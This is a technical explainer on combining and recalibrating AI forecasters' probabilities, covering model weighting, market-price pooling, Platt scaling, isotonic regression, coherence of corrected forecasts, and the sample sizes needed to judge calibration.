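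If the models differ in accuracy, the weights can determine whether combining them helps. Suppose the errors of a weaker model have a standard deviation 1.2 times that of a stronger model, and the correlation between them is 0.7. An equal average of the two has an error variance 3% higher than the stronger model's. If the weaker model gets a weight of 0.21, the variance is 3% lower than the stronger model's. In general, a weaker model should get a positive weight if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is 1/1.2, or 0.83.

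In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 tournament questions. Researchers have since studied which models to combine and how to weight them.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested how best to divide five runs among five models, using 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. The researchers scored all 101 divisions that gave no model more than three runs. The best division gave two runs to the specially trained gpt-oss-120b, one each to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none to Kimi K2.5.

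Grok 4 was the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. On a score where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100, the best combination without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points lower than the best combination of all the models. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Those two gave such similar forecasts that one could replace the other.

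The study is weaker evidence about real sets of five runs than it seems. Aitchison and colleagues ran each model three times and used the average as its forecast, even when the model had only one of the five places. This averaging had already reduced each model's random variation before they compared weights. They also allowed each model at most three places, so no model could fill all five. But in a separate calculation with three models and no such limit, the best mix still used all three, with weights of 0.56 for the specially trained model, 0.26 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.18 for GPT-5.

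They also used the same 113 questions to choose the best division and to score it, so the score probably overstates how well that division would do on new questions. They give no confidence intervals, and they trust the ranking of the models' contributions more than the size of each contribution.

### Learning weights from past questions

Douven tested whether a forecaster can learn good weights from earlier questions. He had 15 models, without search access, forecast 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Of these, 94 resolved after every model's training data ended. On those 94, the plain mean of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. Douven used the other 160 questions to fit a logistic regression that took the 15 forecasts as inputs. It scored 0.241 on the 94 later questions, and a small neural network scored 0.264.

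The regression improved greatly on the mean, but it only just beat the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Much of its gain probably came from making forecasts less confident. Douven also looked for a simple formula that imitates the neural network. He found one that subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and puts the difference x into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The formula can't give an answer below 0.27 or above 0.73, yet it scored 0.243. (That score may be slightly too good, because the network behind the formula had trained on about half of the 94 questions.)

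The regression recovered some information that the mean had lost. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the regression gave the event that happened a higher forecast in 63% of pairs. The mean did so in 50%, the same as guessing. With 94 questions, guessing would reach 62% only about one time in forty.

Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, and a model's own accuracy made almost no difference. This fits the theory that independent errors are valuable, but 15 weights are a lot to estimate from 160 questions.

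Some models may also have learned the outcomes of the earlier questions in training, a problem researchers call contamination. Douven compared the average of ten models from the large AI companies with the average of five small models that run on a personal computer. The small models' Brier score was 36% higher on his original 208 questions, most of them from the earlier period, but only 9% higher on the 94 later questions. Fitting weights to contaminated questions can give a model more weight because it remembers the answers.

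Weighting forecasts better can't make up for missing information. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when it answered. It scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, where lower is better. The sample is small, but the difference is far larger than any gain they got from averaging.

### Can two weaker models replace a stronger one?

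Peng and colleagues used the records of 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench to test whether a pair of weaker forecasters can match the strongest one. They formed 16 groups of forecasters, and the members of each group had all answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they compared the strongest forecaster with every pair of weaker ones. They fitted each pair's weights on a random half of the questions and scored the pair on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster.

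The weights were fitted on training data, but the winning pairs were identified by their test scores. The largest group had 18 forecasters, which made 136 pairs that excluded the strongest one, and some of those would do well on the test questions by luck. The strongest forecaster was also chosen by test score, so luck helped it too, but there were only 18 candidates. A user would have to choose a pair before knowing the test results. Of all 1,121 pairs, 315 (28%) matched or beat the strongest forecaster in their group when the weights were fitted, compared with only 6% when the weights were equal.

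The fitted weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can also correct for models that give probabilities that are too high. One could make a similar correction to a single model. In one group, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large a weight of 0.23, so when both models forecast 0.60, the combined forecast was 0.41. In the same group, 27 of the 28 weaker pairs matched or beat the strongest forecaster, which suggests that much of the gain came from this correction.

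Peng and colleagues checked for this by recalibrating each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups but matched or beat the best pair in only 2, so combining two models does seem to add something. However, they didn't recalibrate the strongest forecaster, so we can't tell how many pairs would have beaten a recalibrated version of it.

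Larger combinations did little better than pairs. The number of successful groups was 11 with two weaker models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. People often use weaker models to save money, but only 2 of the 16 groups had a pair that matched or beat the strongest forecaster at a lower combined price.

### Adding a market price

A forecaster can combine a market price with an AI's forecast in the same way. Alur and colleagues looked for the weighted average of the two with the lowest Brier score. To test the average fairly, they scored each question with weights fitted to all the others.

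| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Combined | Weight on AI | Weight on price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid prediction markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

On the liquid markets, where people trade a lot, the AI was less accurate than the price but still improved it. A weighted version of the identity at the start of this section explains how. Let A and M be the Brier scores of the AI and the market, w the weight on the AI, and D the average squared difference between the AI's forecast and the price. Then

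combined score = wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

Putting in the scores for the liquid markets gives a D of about 0.045, which means that the AI and the price were typically about 21 percentage points apart. The weight that minimises the combined score is

w = 1/2 − (A − M)/(2D)

With these numbers, the weight is 0.33, the same as in the regression. The formula also shows that a less accurate AI is worth including only if D is larger than the gap between the two Brier scores, which is 0.015 here.

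An AI that mostly repeats the price fails this test, because D is then close to zero. GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench closely followed the prices in its prompt, so averaging them with those prices would gain little. A forecaster that plans to average with the price afterwards should therefore keep the price out of its runs. Murphy instead put the price in the prompt, which also helped. The two systems differ in too many other ways to show which method is better.

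Other forecasters can't simply copy the weights of 0.33 and 0.67. On the liquid markets, the 95% interval for the AI's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so the AI clearly added something, but how much is uncertain. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI was more accurate than the price, and the interval for its weight ran from 0.42 to 1.00. Combining the two did slightly worse there than using the AI alone.

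## How should an AI correct its forecasts from its track record?

Averaging can't remove an error that all of an AI's runs and models share, but the AI's past forecasts may reveal it. Suppose an AI has said 30% on many questions, and only 20% of those events happened. The next time it says 30%, its user might do better to assume 20%. The statistician Philip Dawid gives much the same example, about rain, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Recalibration extends the idea to every forecast by using past forecasts and outcomes to fit a function that turns each raw probability into a corrected one.

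### Platt scaling

Platt scaling is a recalibration method with two parameters, a and b:

corrected log odds = a + b × raw log odds

The slope b changes how far the forecasts lie from 0.5, and the intercept a moves them all up or down.

| Raw forecast | a = 0, b = √3 | a = 0, b = 0.5 | a = −0.54, b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
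| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The first setting suits a forecaster that stays too close to 0.5, the second suits one whose forecasts are too extreme, and the third suits one that gives "yes" too high a probability. People call both of the last two faults "overconfidence", although each needs a different correction.

The forecaster fits a and b by finding the values that would have given the best log score on its resolved questions. This is a logistic regression with the raw log odds as its only input. If b is positive, the correction keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't make the forecaster better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

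*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three models with extra training by only 0.001 to 0.007. The models' ability to rank cases hardly changed. The researchers fitted this correction to labelled cases from the same subject areas, so they treat these gains as an upper limit.

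When an AI averages log odds, Platt scaling and extremising are the same operation. If L is the average log odds of several runs, Platt scaling with a = 0 gives bL, which is the formula for extremising from 0.5 by a factor of b. Alur and colleagues prove this equivalence. Other values of a correspond to other starting points, because extremising from log odds of L₀ by a factor d gives

L₀ + d(L − L₀) = (1 − d)L₀ + dL

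This is Platt scaling with b = d and a = (1 − d)L₀. For example, extremising from a starting point of 10% by a factor of √3 is Platt scaling with a = 1.61 and b = 1.73. An AI that fits both parameters therefore estimates the starting point from its record, but it uses the same starting point for every question.

The equivalence fails if the AI averages probabilities instead of log-odds. If two runs give 0.6 and 0.9, their mean is 0.75, which Platt scaling with b = √3 raises to 0.87. Averaging the runs' log-odds and then extremising by √3 gives 0.90.

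### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that the right correction is a straight line in log odds. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw forecast should never get a lower corrected one. Suppose a forecaster has used four probabilities, 20 times each:

| Raw forecast | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Corrected forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
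| 0.4 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The frequencies for 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the method merges the two groups and assigns the combined frequency, 16 out of 40, to both.

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve if it has enough data, but with little data it fits noise and may merge forecasts that the forecaster had good reason to separate. It can also return 0 or 1. If all 20 events forecast at 0.8 had happened, it would change every later forecast of 0.8 to 1, and a single miss would then make the log score infinite.

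Results are mixed on whether isotonic regression or Platt scaling works better. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrated forecasts from an outside source on 4,974 questions and found almost no difference, with Brier scores of 0.0756 for isotonic regression and 0.0757 for Platt scaling. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which deals with language models' confidence in their answers, found Platt scaling consistently better.

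### Sharing a correction across kinds of question

One AI may need different corrections for different kinds of questions. Murphy reports that his system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from the economic database DBnomics. The system took its DBnomics forecasts from a statistical model, so the language model probably didn't cause the underconfidence. A single correction curve would be a compromise between the two sets of questions, while separate curves would each have less data.

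Hierarchical recalibration lets the groups share data. Murphy's version uses the same a and b for all sources and adds an offset for each one:

corrected log odds = a + offset for the source + b × raw log odds

The fit penalises large offsets, so a source with few questions stays close to the shared curve. An offset can raise or lower all of a source's forecasts, but moving both high and low forecasts toward 50% would take a different b.

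*When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits both a and b to all resolved questions, fits them again to each kind of question, and takes a weighted average of the two fits. The second fit gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions of that kind. Suppose b is 1.5 over all questions but 0.8 for elections. With 10 resolved election questions, the weight is 1/6 and the combined b is 1.38, so the AI still pushes its election forecasts away from 0.5. With 450 questions, the weight is 0.9 and the combined b is 0.87, so the AI pulls them slightly towards 0.5.

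### What corrections gained the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on the ForecastBench questions where the mean of ten runs had scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Constant of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremised log-odds pool | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
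| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The constant √3 comes from a theorem that doesn't apply to log odds, but it let Alur and colleagues correct their forecasts without fitting anything to the benchmark. The correction lowered the Brier score by 0.0064. Averaging ten runs had already lowered the score by 0.0059 or 0.0042, depending on which of their two single-run scores is the baseline. When they instead fitted the slope to the benchmark, scoring each question with a correction fitted to the other questions, the score fell by only 0.0005 more than it had with √3.

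The last column is closer to what a user faces when past questions differ from new ones. Platt scaling kept about half of its gain there, while isotonic regression kept only about a seventh. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve, which had probably learned details of the other benchmark that didn't carry over.

Most of the improvement came from raw forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. The correction barely moves forecasts near 0.5, and there is little room to improve forecasts near 0 or 1. Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 has a larger effect, but it improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. If they happen less often than that, it makes the expected score worse.

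### Do language models hedge?

Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to language models hedging towards 0.5, which they suspect is a side effect of training on human feedback. In one of their two examples, o3, the OpenAI model behind most of their results, was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and o3 calculated that it had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

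The other example is less convincing. The model gave a corporate bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, and the index rose. But the model had found a historical base rate of about 61%, so 60% was a reasonable forecast. The correction would raise it to 67% without any evidence that this month was better than usual.

Other explanations are possible. An average of differing forecasts tends to be underconfident even if each forecast is calibrated, though these runs differed too little for this to explain much. The mix of questions may matter more, because ForecastBench has many that are nearly certain, like the one about Cielo, and any caution on those worsens the score. The superforecasters' median also scored best with a slope of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster, and training on human feedback can't explain why a group of people needed so much extremising.

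Later tests don't support a general rule that language models need extremising. Murphy saw small gains in preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5. Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points with market prices in the prompt and by 1.48 without them. His hierarchical version raised it by 0.98 and 1.80 points respectively. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, he found no overall gain distinguishable from chance. His test may be biased in favour of the correction, because the data for fitting it could include the same question with a different date.

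In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that the correction, with the constant √3, worsened the Brier score of a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 with search from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Some of the same researchers ran this test, again on ForecastBench, so the change of model may well be part of the reason. But the questions were also newer, and the forecasts weren't averages of ten runs.

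### Signs of overconfidence

Several studies report the opposite fault. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel, in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that models' probabilities on prediction markets exceed the observed frequencies, and that versions that reason for longer have larger calibration errors. The survey may be describing the same study. If the probabilities are too high, correcting them requires a lower a, not just a change to b.

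*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives another example of this fault. A model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine of the conjectures, or 10%.

| Raw forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
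| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

A Platt line through the first and fourth rows has a slope of about 1.7 and an intercept of about −3.2. So the model's forecasts needed roughly the slope that Alur and colleagues used, plus a very large downward shift. Applying the slope alone would have made the forecasts worse by raising their average to about 0.7. Nine successes are too few to estimate either parameter precisely, but the forecasts clearly needed to be shifted down.

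The model's Brier score was 0.351. Replacing each forecast with the share of questions in its row that resolved yes would lower the score to 0.083, though that correction is calculated from the same answers used to score it. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the forecasts overall, since answering 0.103 every time would score 0.093.

No single correction seems to suit all current models. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models made similar predictions for 104 football matches but differed sharply in calibration. So an AI forecaster has to measure its own errors on questions like the ones it will face.

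### A correction that reads the question

Since the fault can vary from question to question, a correction might do better if it also used the question's text. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such correction, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. This small language model, with about a billion parameters, reads the question and another model's forecast, then outputs a mixture of five beta distributions for the event's true probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

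Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on outcomes and on human forecasts. The calibrator can't learn the variance from outcomes alone. For example, the beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they get the same score whatever happens, although the second is much wider. For the variance, they used the spread of forecasters' probabilities on Metaculus, which shows how much the forecasters disagreed, and the spread of prices over time on Polymarket.

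The calibrator was tested on the 1,614 most recent of 11,355 resolved questions. It was generally more accurate and better calibrated than the traditional corrections, and it also improved forecasts on questions from Kalshi, which was not in its training data.

Unlike Platt scaling, the calibrator can correct two forecasts of 0.6 differently. It might learn, for instance, that a certain kind of proposed law rarely passes, and lower the forecast for such a law. It is therefore partly a second forecaster, and when it improves a model's accuracy, the improvement may come from new information as well as from better calibration.

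### Why a single curve breaks coherence

A correction can improve individual forecasts but make them inconsistent with one another. Suppose exactly one of three parties will lead the next government, and an AI gives each a 1/3 chance. Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = √3 turns each 1/3 into 0.23, so they add up to only 0.69. If the AI sold contracts at these prices, each paying $1 if its party leads the government, someone could buy all three for 69 cents and be certain to collect a dollar.

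No choice of curve avoids this problem. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reported an early version of the theorem, and *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) gives a short proof. Suppose an agent's probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the probability axioms, and a curve f corrects all of them. If the agent considers n outcomes equally likely and exactly one of them will happen, it gives each a probability of 1/n, and the curve maps this to f(1/n). The corrected probabilities must still add up to 1, so n × f(1/n) = 1, and f(1/n) = 1/n.

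The agent gives probability k/n to the event that one of k of these outcomes happens, and the curve changes this to f(k/n). For the corrected probabilities to be coherent, f(k/n) must equal the sum of the corrected probabilities of the k outcomes, which is k/n. So the curve leaves every fraction unchanged, and if it never falls, it must leave every other probability unchanged too. The proof needs sets of n equally likely outcomes for every n, but the agent can construct these from any quantity with a continuous distribution, such as tomorrow's temperature.

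The theorem rules out corrections that depend only on the stated probability. It leaves open whether a coherent agent is calibrated and whether someone can correct its forecasts in other ways. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain too often. One can change an 80% chance of rain to 70% and the 20% chance of no rain to 30%, and the two still add up to 1. But one can't lower every 80% forecast to 70% regardless of the event.

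The theorem also assumes that the raw probabilities are coherent, and those of language models often aren't. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about an event and, separately, about its opposite, the two probabilities often failed to add up to 1. A correction can magnify such errors. If the model gives an event 0.7 and its opposite 0.4, the sum is 1.10, and multiplying the log-odds of both by √3 raises it to 1.14. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling made the violations 28% larger for groups of exclusive outcomes, including pairs of an event and its opposite.

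A single correction curve may help when forecasts are incoherent, but Kadane and Fischhoff warn against relying on one. When people choose between two answers and say how sure they are, they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A curve fitted to easy questions would then raise confidence on hard questions, where it already tends to be too high. This pattern could also explain some of the conflicting results for language models.

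### Making corrected forecasts add up

The simplest fix is to renormalise, dividing each corrected probability by the sum of all of them. Three values of 0.23 then go back to 1/3 each. It may be better to extremise from a prior instead of from 0.5. Suppose the AI started with 1/3 for each party, and its forecasts are now 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Correction with a factor of √3 | Party A | Party B | Party C | Sum |
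| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Each party from 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.770 |
| Each party from 0.5, then renormalise | 0.649 | 0.243 | 0.108 | 1.000 |
| Each party from 1/3 | 0.624 | 0.277 | 0.131 | 1.032 |
| All three together from 1/3 | 0.618 | 0.255 | 0.126 | 1.000 |

Extremising from 0.5 leaves party A's probability unchanged, although the AI has found evidence in its favour. Extremising from 1/3 treats the rise from 1/3 to 0.5 as evidence and raises the probability further. The probabilities then sum to 1.03, which is much closer to 1.

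The last row corrects the parties together. Each party has a prior π and a forecast p, and gets a weight of

π × (p/π)^b

which the AI divides by the sum of all the weights. This formula also handles a change in how the question divides the outcomes. Suppose the AI splits party C into two wings, and both the prior and the forecast divide equally between them. The wings' combined weight is then the same as party C's was, so the forecasts for A and B don't change. If the AI extremised from 0.5 and then renormalised, the split would change both.

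To stay coherent, the AI must also calculate the probability of "A or B" by adding the two corrected probabilities, which gives 0.874. Extremising its raw 0.8 for "A or B" directly from a prior of 2/3 would give 0.869.

For separate yes/no questions, the same approach starts from each question's own base rate. The bond index forecast of 60% would then move to 59% instead of 67%, because it was just below the base rate. This works only if the AI started from that base rate.

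Another repair, projection, replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set, measured by squared distance. It needs neither a prior nor a track record. For example, forecasts of 0.7 for an event and 0.4 for its opposite become 0.65 and 0.35. Projection always improves the average Brier score of the set, here from 0.125 to 0.1225 if the event happens and from 0.425 to 0.4225 if it doesn't. But a single forecast can get worse, as the forecast for the event does here if the event happens, because it fell from 0.7 to 0.65. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, projection removed all the consistency violations and lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%.

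They got a larger improvement by training a language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. The model lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. When they removed the reasoning from its input, the improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of each original forecast lowered the score by 6.6%, so some of the trained model's advantage may come from having extra forecasts to work with.

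### When to refit or drop a correction

A new model needs a new correction, because the old one may push its forecasts the wrong way, as √3 did with GPT-5.1. The AI can test the new model on questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, with searches restricted to what was available at the time. Until it has results, making no correction is probably safest. The same applies after a major change to the prompt or search tool, or after adding market prices, since any of these can change how cautious the forecasts are.

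A correction can fail just as badly on a new kind of question. For example, a correction that stretches forecasts away from 0.5 would have raised the estimates for the 87 conjectures, which were already far too high. If the AI has some results for the new kind, it can use the weight n/(n + 50) to combine them with its general record.

An AI with few resolved questions overall can use the same weight to shrink its fitted correction towards a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves forecasts unchanged. Suppose it has 25 resolved questions and fits a slope of b = 1.9. The weight is 25/(25 + 50) = 1/3, so it should use a slope of 1 + 0.9/3 = 1.3. An AI with a longer record can test values other than 50. Isotonic regression is a poor choice for a short record because it is flexible enough to fit noise.

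The AI should keep its raw forecasts as well as the corrected ones, because it needs the raw ones to refit the correction. It should fit each correction only to questions that had resolved before it made the forecast being corrected, then compare how the corrected and raw forecasts score on later questions. If the correction stops improving the scores, the AI can drop it.

### Correct first or pool first?

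If the AI averages log odds and uses the same a and b for every run, it gets the same result whether it corrects before or after averaging, because the average of a + bL over the runs is a + b times the average of L.

If the AI averages probabilities, the result depends on whether it pools or corrects first. For runs of 0.6 and 0.9, pooling first gives 0.75, and correcting that gives 0.87. Correcting first gives 0.67 and 0.98, which average 0.82. Averaging tends to make the result underconfident even if each corrected run is perfectly calibrated, so it makes sense to pool repeated runs first and then apply a correction fitted to past pools. The AIA Forecaster works in this order and applies Platt scaling last, after its supervisor has settled on a single probability.

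If one model's forecasts are too high and another's are too close to 0.5, a single correction can't fix both, which is a reason to correct each model before pooling. The pool may then need a final correction, because the models' forecasts draw on partly independent evidence. But correcting five models with two parameters each means fitting ten parameters, and the final correction adds two more. With a short record, the AI will probably do better to pool first and fit only one correction.

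The AI should also avoid correcting the same fault twice. If it multiplies each model's log odds by √3 and then does the same to the pooled log odds, the total factor is 3, which turns 0.60 into 0.77. If the pool will include a market price, the AI should correct its own forecast before adding the price. Otherwise the correction for the language model's fault would also change a price of 0.70 to 0.81.

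## How many resolved questions does it take to show that an AI is calibrated?

Before correcting an AI's forecasts, its user needs to know whether they are off by more than luck would explain. Suppose the AI has given 70% to each of 50 unrelated events. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, the share of those events that happen will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

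About 95% of the time, the share will be within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.70, a margin of 13 percentage points. So if only 60% of the events happened, the AI could still be calibrated. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, and a margin of 3 points requires

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 900

resolved questions, all with a forecast of 70%.

A reliability diagram makes this comparison along the whole scale. It plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast there, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. With ten evenly spaced bins, getting a margin of 3 percentage points in every bin takes about 7,000 independent questions. Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison had 99 questions. Even a calibrated forecaster has a 40% chance of getting at least one of its ten points outside that point's 95% range, so one such point is not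 enough to show miscalibration.

Rare events need a tighter margin, because a margin of 3 percentage points is too wide to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. Narrowing the margin to half a point around 1% takes about 1,500 forecasts.

A record of resolved questions can only rule out calibration errors above a certain size, so the user should decide beforehand how large an error would matter. If events given a 70% probability really happen 65% of the time, the user needs about 675 resolved forecasts at 70% to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

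### Why measured calibration error is above zero

Luck also inflates the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE averages the sizes of the gaps in the bins, so a gap above the diagonal can't cancel one below it. If a bin holds n forecasts near p, a calibrated forecaster's gap has an average size of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows a calibrated forecaster's expected ECE if its forecasts are spread evenly over the bins and the questions are independent.

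| Resolved questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Adding bins raises the figure because each bin then has fewer forecasts. Using fewer bins lowers it but can hide real errors that cancel within a bin.

In one of Murphy's comparisons, his system had an ECE of 0.083 on 154 events. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.08 on that many independent events with ten evenly filled bins. That average would be lower if most forecasts were near 0 or 1, but 0.083 alone is weak evidence of miscalibration.

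One remedy is to square the gaps and subtract the estimated part due to chance. Suppose 30 of the 50 events given a probability of 70% happened. The squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and the estimated part due to chance is 0.6 × 0.4/49 = 0.0049. That leaves 0.0051, which corresponds to a gap of about 7 points. If 32 events had happened, the result would be −0.0011. The analyst should keep such negative values when averaging over bins, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

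Simulation works for any choice of bins. The analyst keeps the AI's forecasts, randomly generates an outcome for each one using its stated probability, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often a calibrated forecaster making the same forecasts would get an ECE at least as high as the real one.

Other tests, such as Spiegelhalter's z-test, don't need bins. The z-test compares a forecaster's Brier score with the score expected if its forecasts were calibrated, which is the average of p(1 − p) over its forecasts p. Suppose an AI answered 100 independent questions, always with 0.1 or 0.9, and the outcome it had given 0.1 occurred 17 times. Its Brier score is 0.146, while the expected score is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.024, so the forecasts look overconfident. But a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this test can't detect errors in such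 forecasts.

The analyst can also fit Platt scaling and check whether the slope differs from 1 and the intercept from 0. With 100 questions spread evenly over the scale, a calibrated forecaster's fitted slope has a margin of error of about 0.4, so a slope of 1.3 would not justify extremising. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 0.13.

### When many questions depend on one event

All these calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. When they aren't, a forecaster can give the right probabilities and still look badly miscalibrated. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. Before the first flip, a forecaster must give the probability of heads for each of the next 100 flips. The right answer is 0.5 every time, but the flips will all land the same way, so the observed frequency of heads is certain to be 0 or 1, as far from 0.5 as a frequency can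 be.

If the forecaster could revise its forecasts after the first flip, it would predict the other 99 with certainty. The problem arises because it makes all the forecasts before any resolves, as an AI does when it answers a batch of questions in one day.

Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n questions at the same probability are worth only

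n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 50 forecasts of 70% are worth about 8, and the margin grows from 13 points to 31. No number of such questions is worth more than 10 independent ones, so the AI could never get the margin down to 3 points.

Questions about politics often have this structure. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 40 policies has a 90% chance of becoming law if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. The right forecast for each policy is 0.5, but either about 90% or about 10% of the policies will become law, depending on which party wins. Ten such elections would provide 400 questions. The margin around 0.5 would be 25 points, but a formula that assumes independence would give 5 points. A war or a financial crisis can link questions in the same way.

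Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this rewards gambling. In the example, a forecaster that says 0.5 for every policy gets a Brier score of 0.25. One that bets on the first party by saying 0.9 every time gets 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses, so its expected score is 0.41, which is much worse. But if some systems on a leaderboard bet on one party and some on the other, the top system will be one that guessed right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, because the same election can still affect every period if only the resolution dates change.

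Dependence between questions can also make a forecaster look better calibrated than its knowledge justifies. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, exactly one of whom will become pope. A forecaster that gives each cardinal a 1% chance will always look perfectly calibrated, even if it knows nothing about them.

The number of questions in a benchmark can therefore overstate how much independent evidence it provides. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) evaluated models on 72,136 yes/no prediction-market questions, but these belonged to 1,367 events. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" has a separate question for each team. The number of events is a better guide, though even separate events can share causes.

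An analyst can account for known links between questions with a cluster bootstrap. The analyst groups all questions that depend on the same election or war into one cluster, draws whole clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original record, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over thousands of repetitions shows the uncertainty. This works poorly with few clusters, and it can't measure uncertainty if every question depends on the same election, because every draw is then identical.

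### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Showing that one forecaster beats another usually takes fewer questions than measuring the calibration of either. Question difficulty is the main source of noise, and comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of that noise. In Murphy's tests of twelve configurations, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance, while differences between configurations accounted for only 2.7%. The rest came from random variation between runs and from some configurations suiting some questions better than others.

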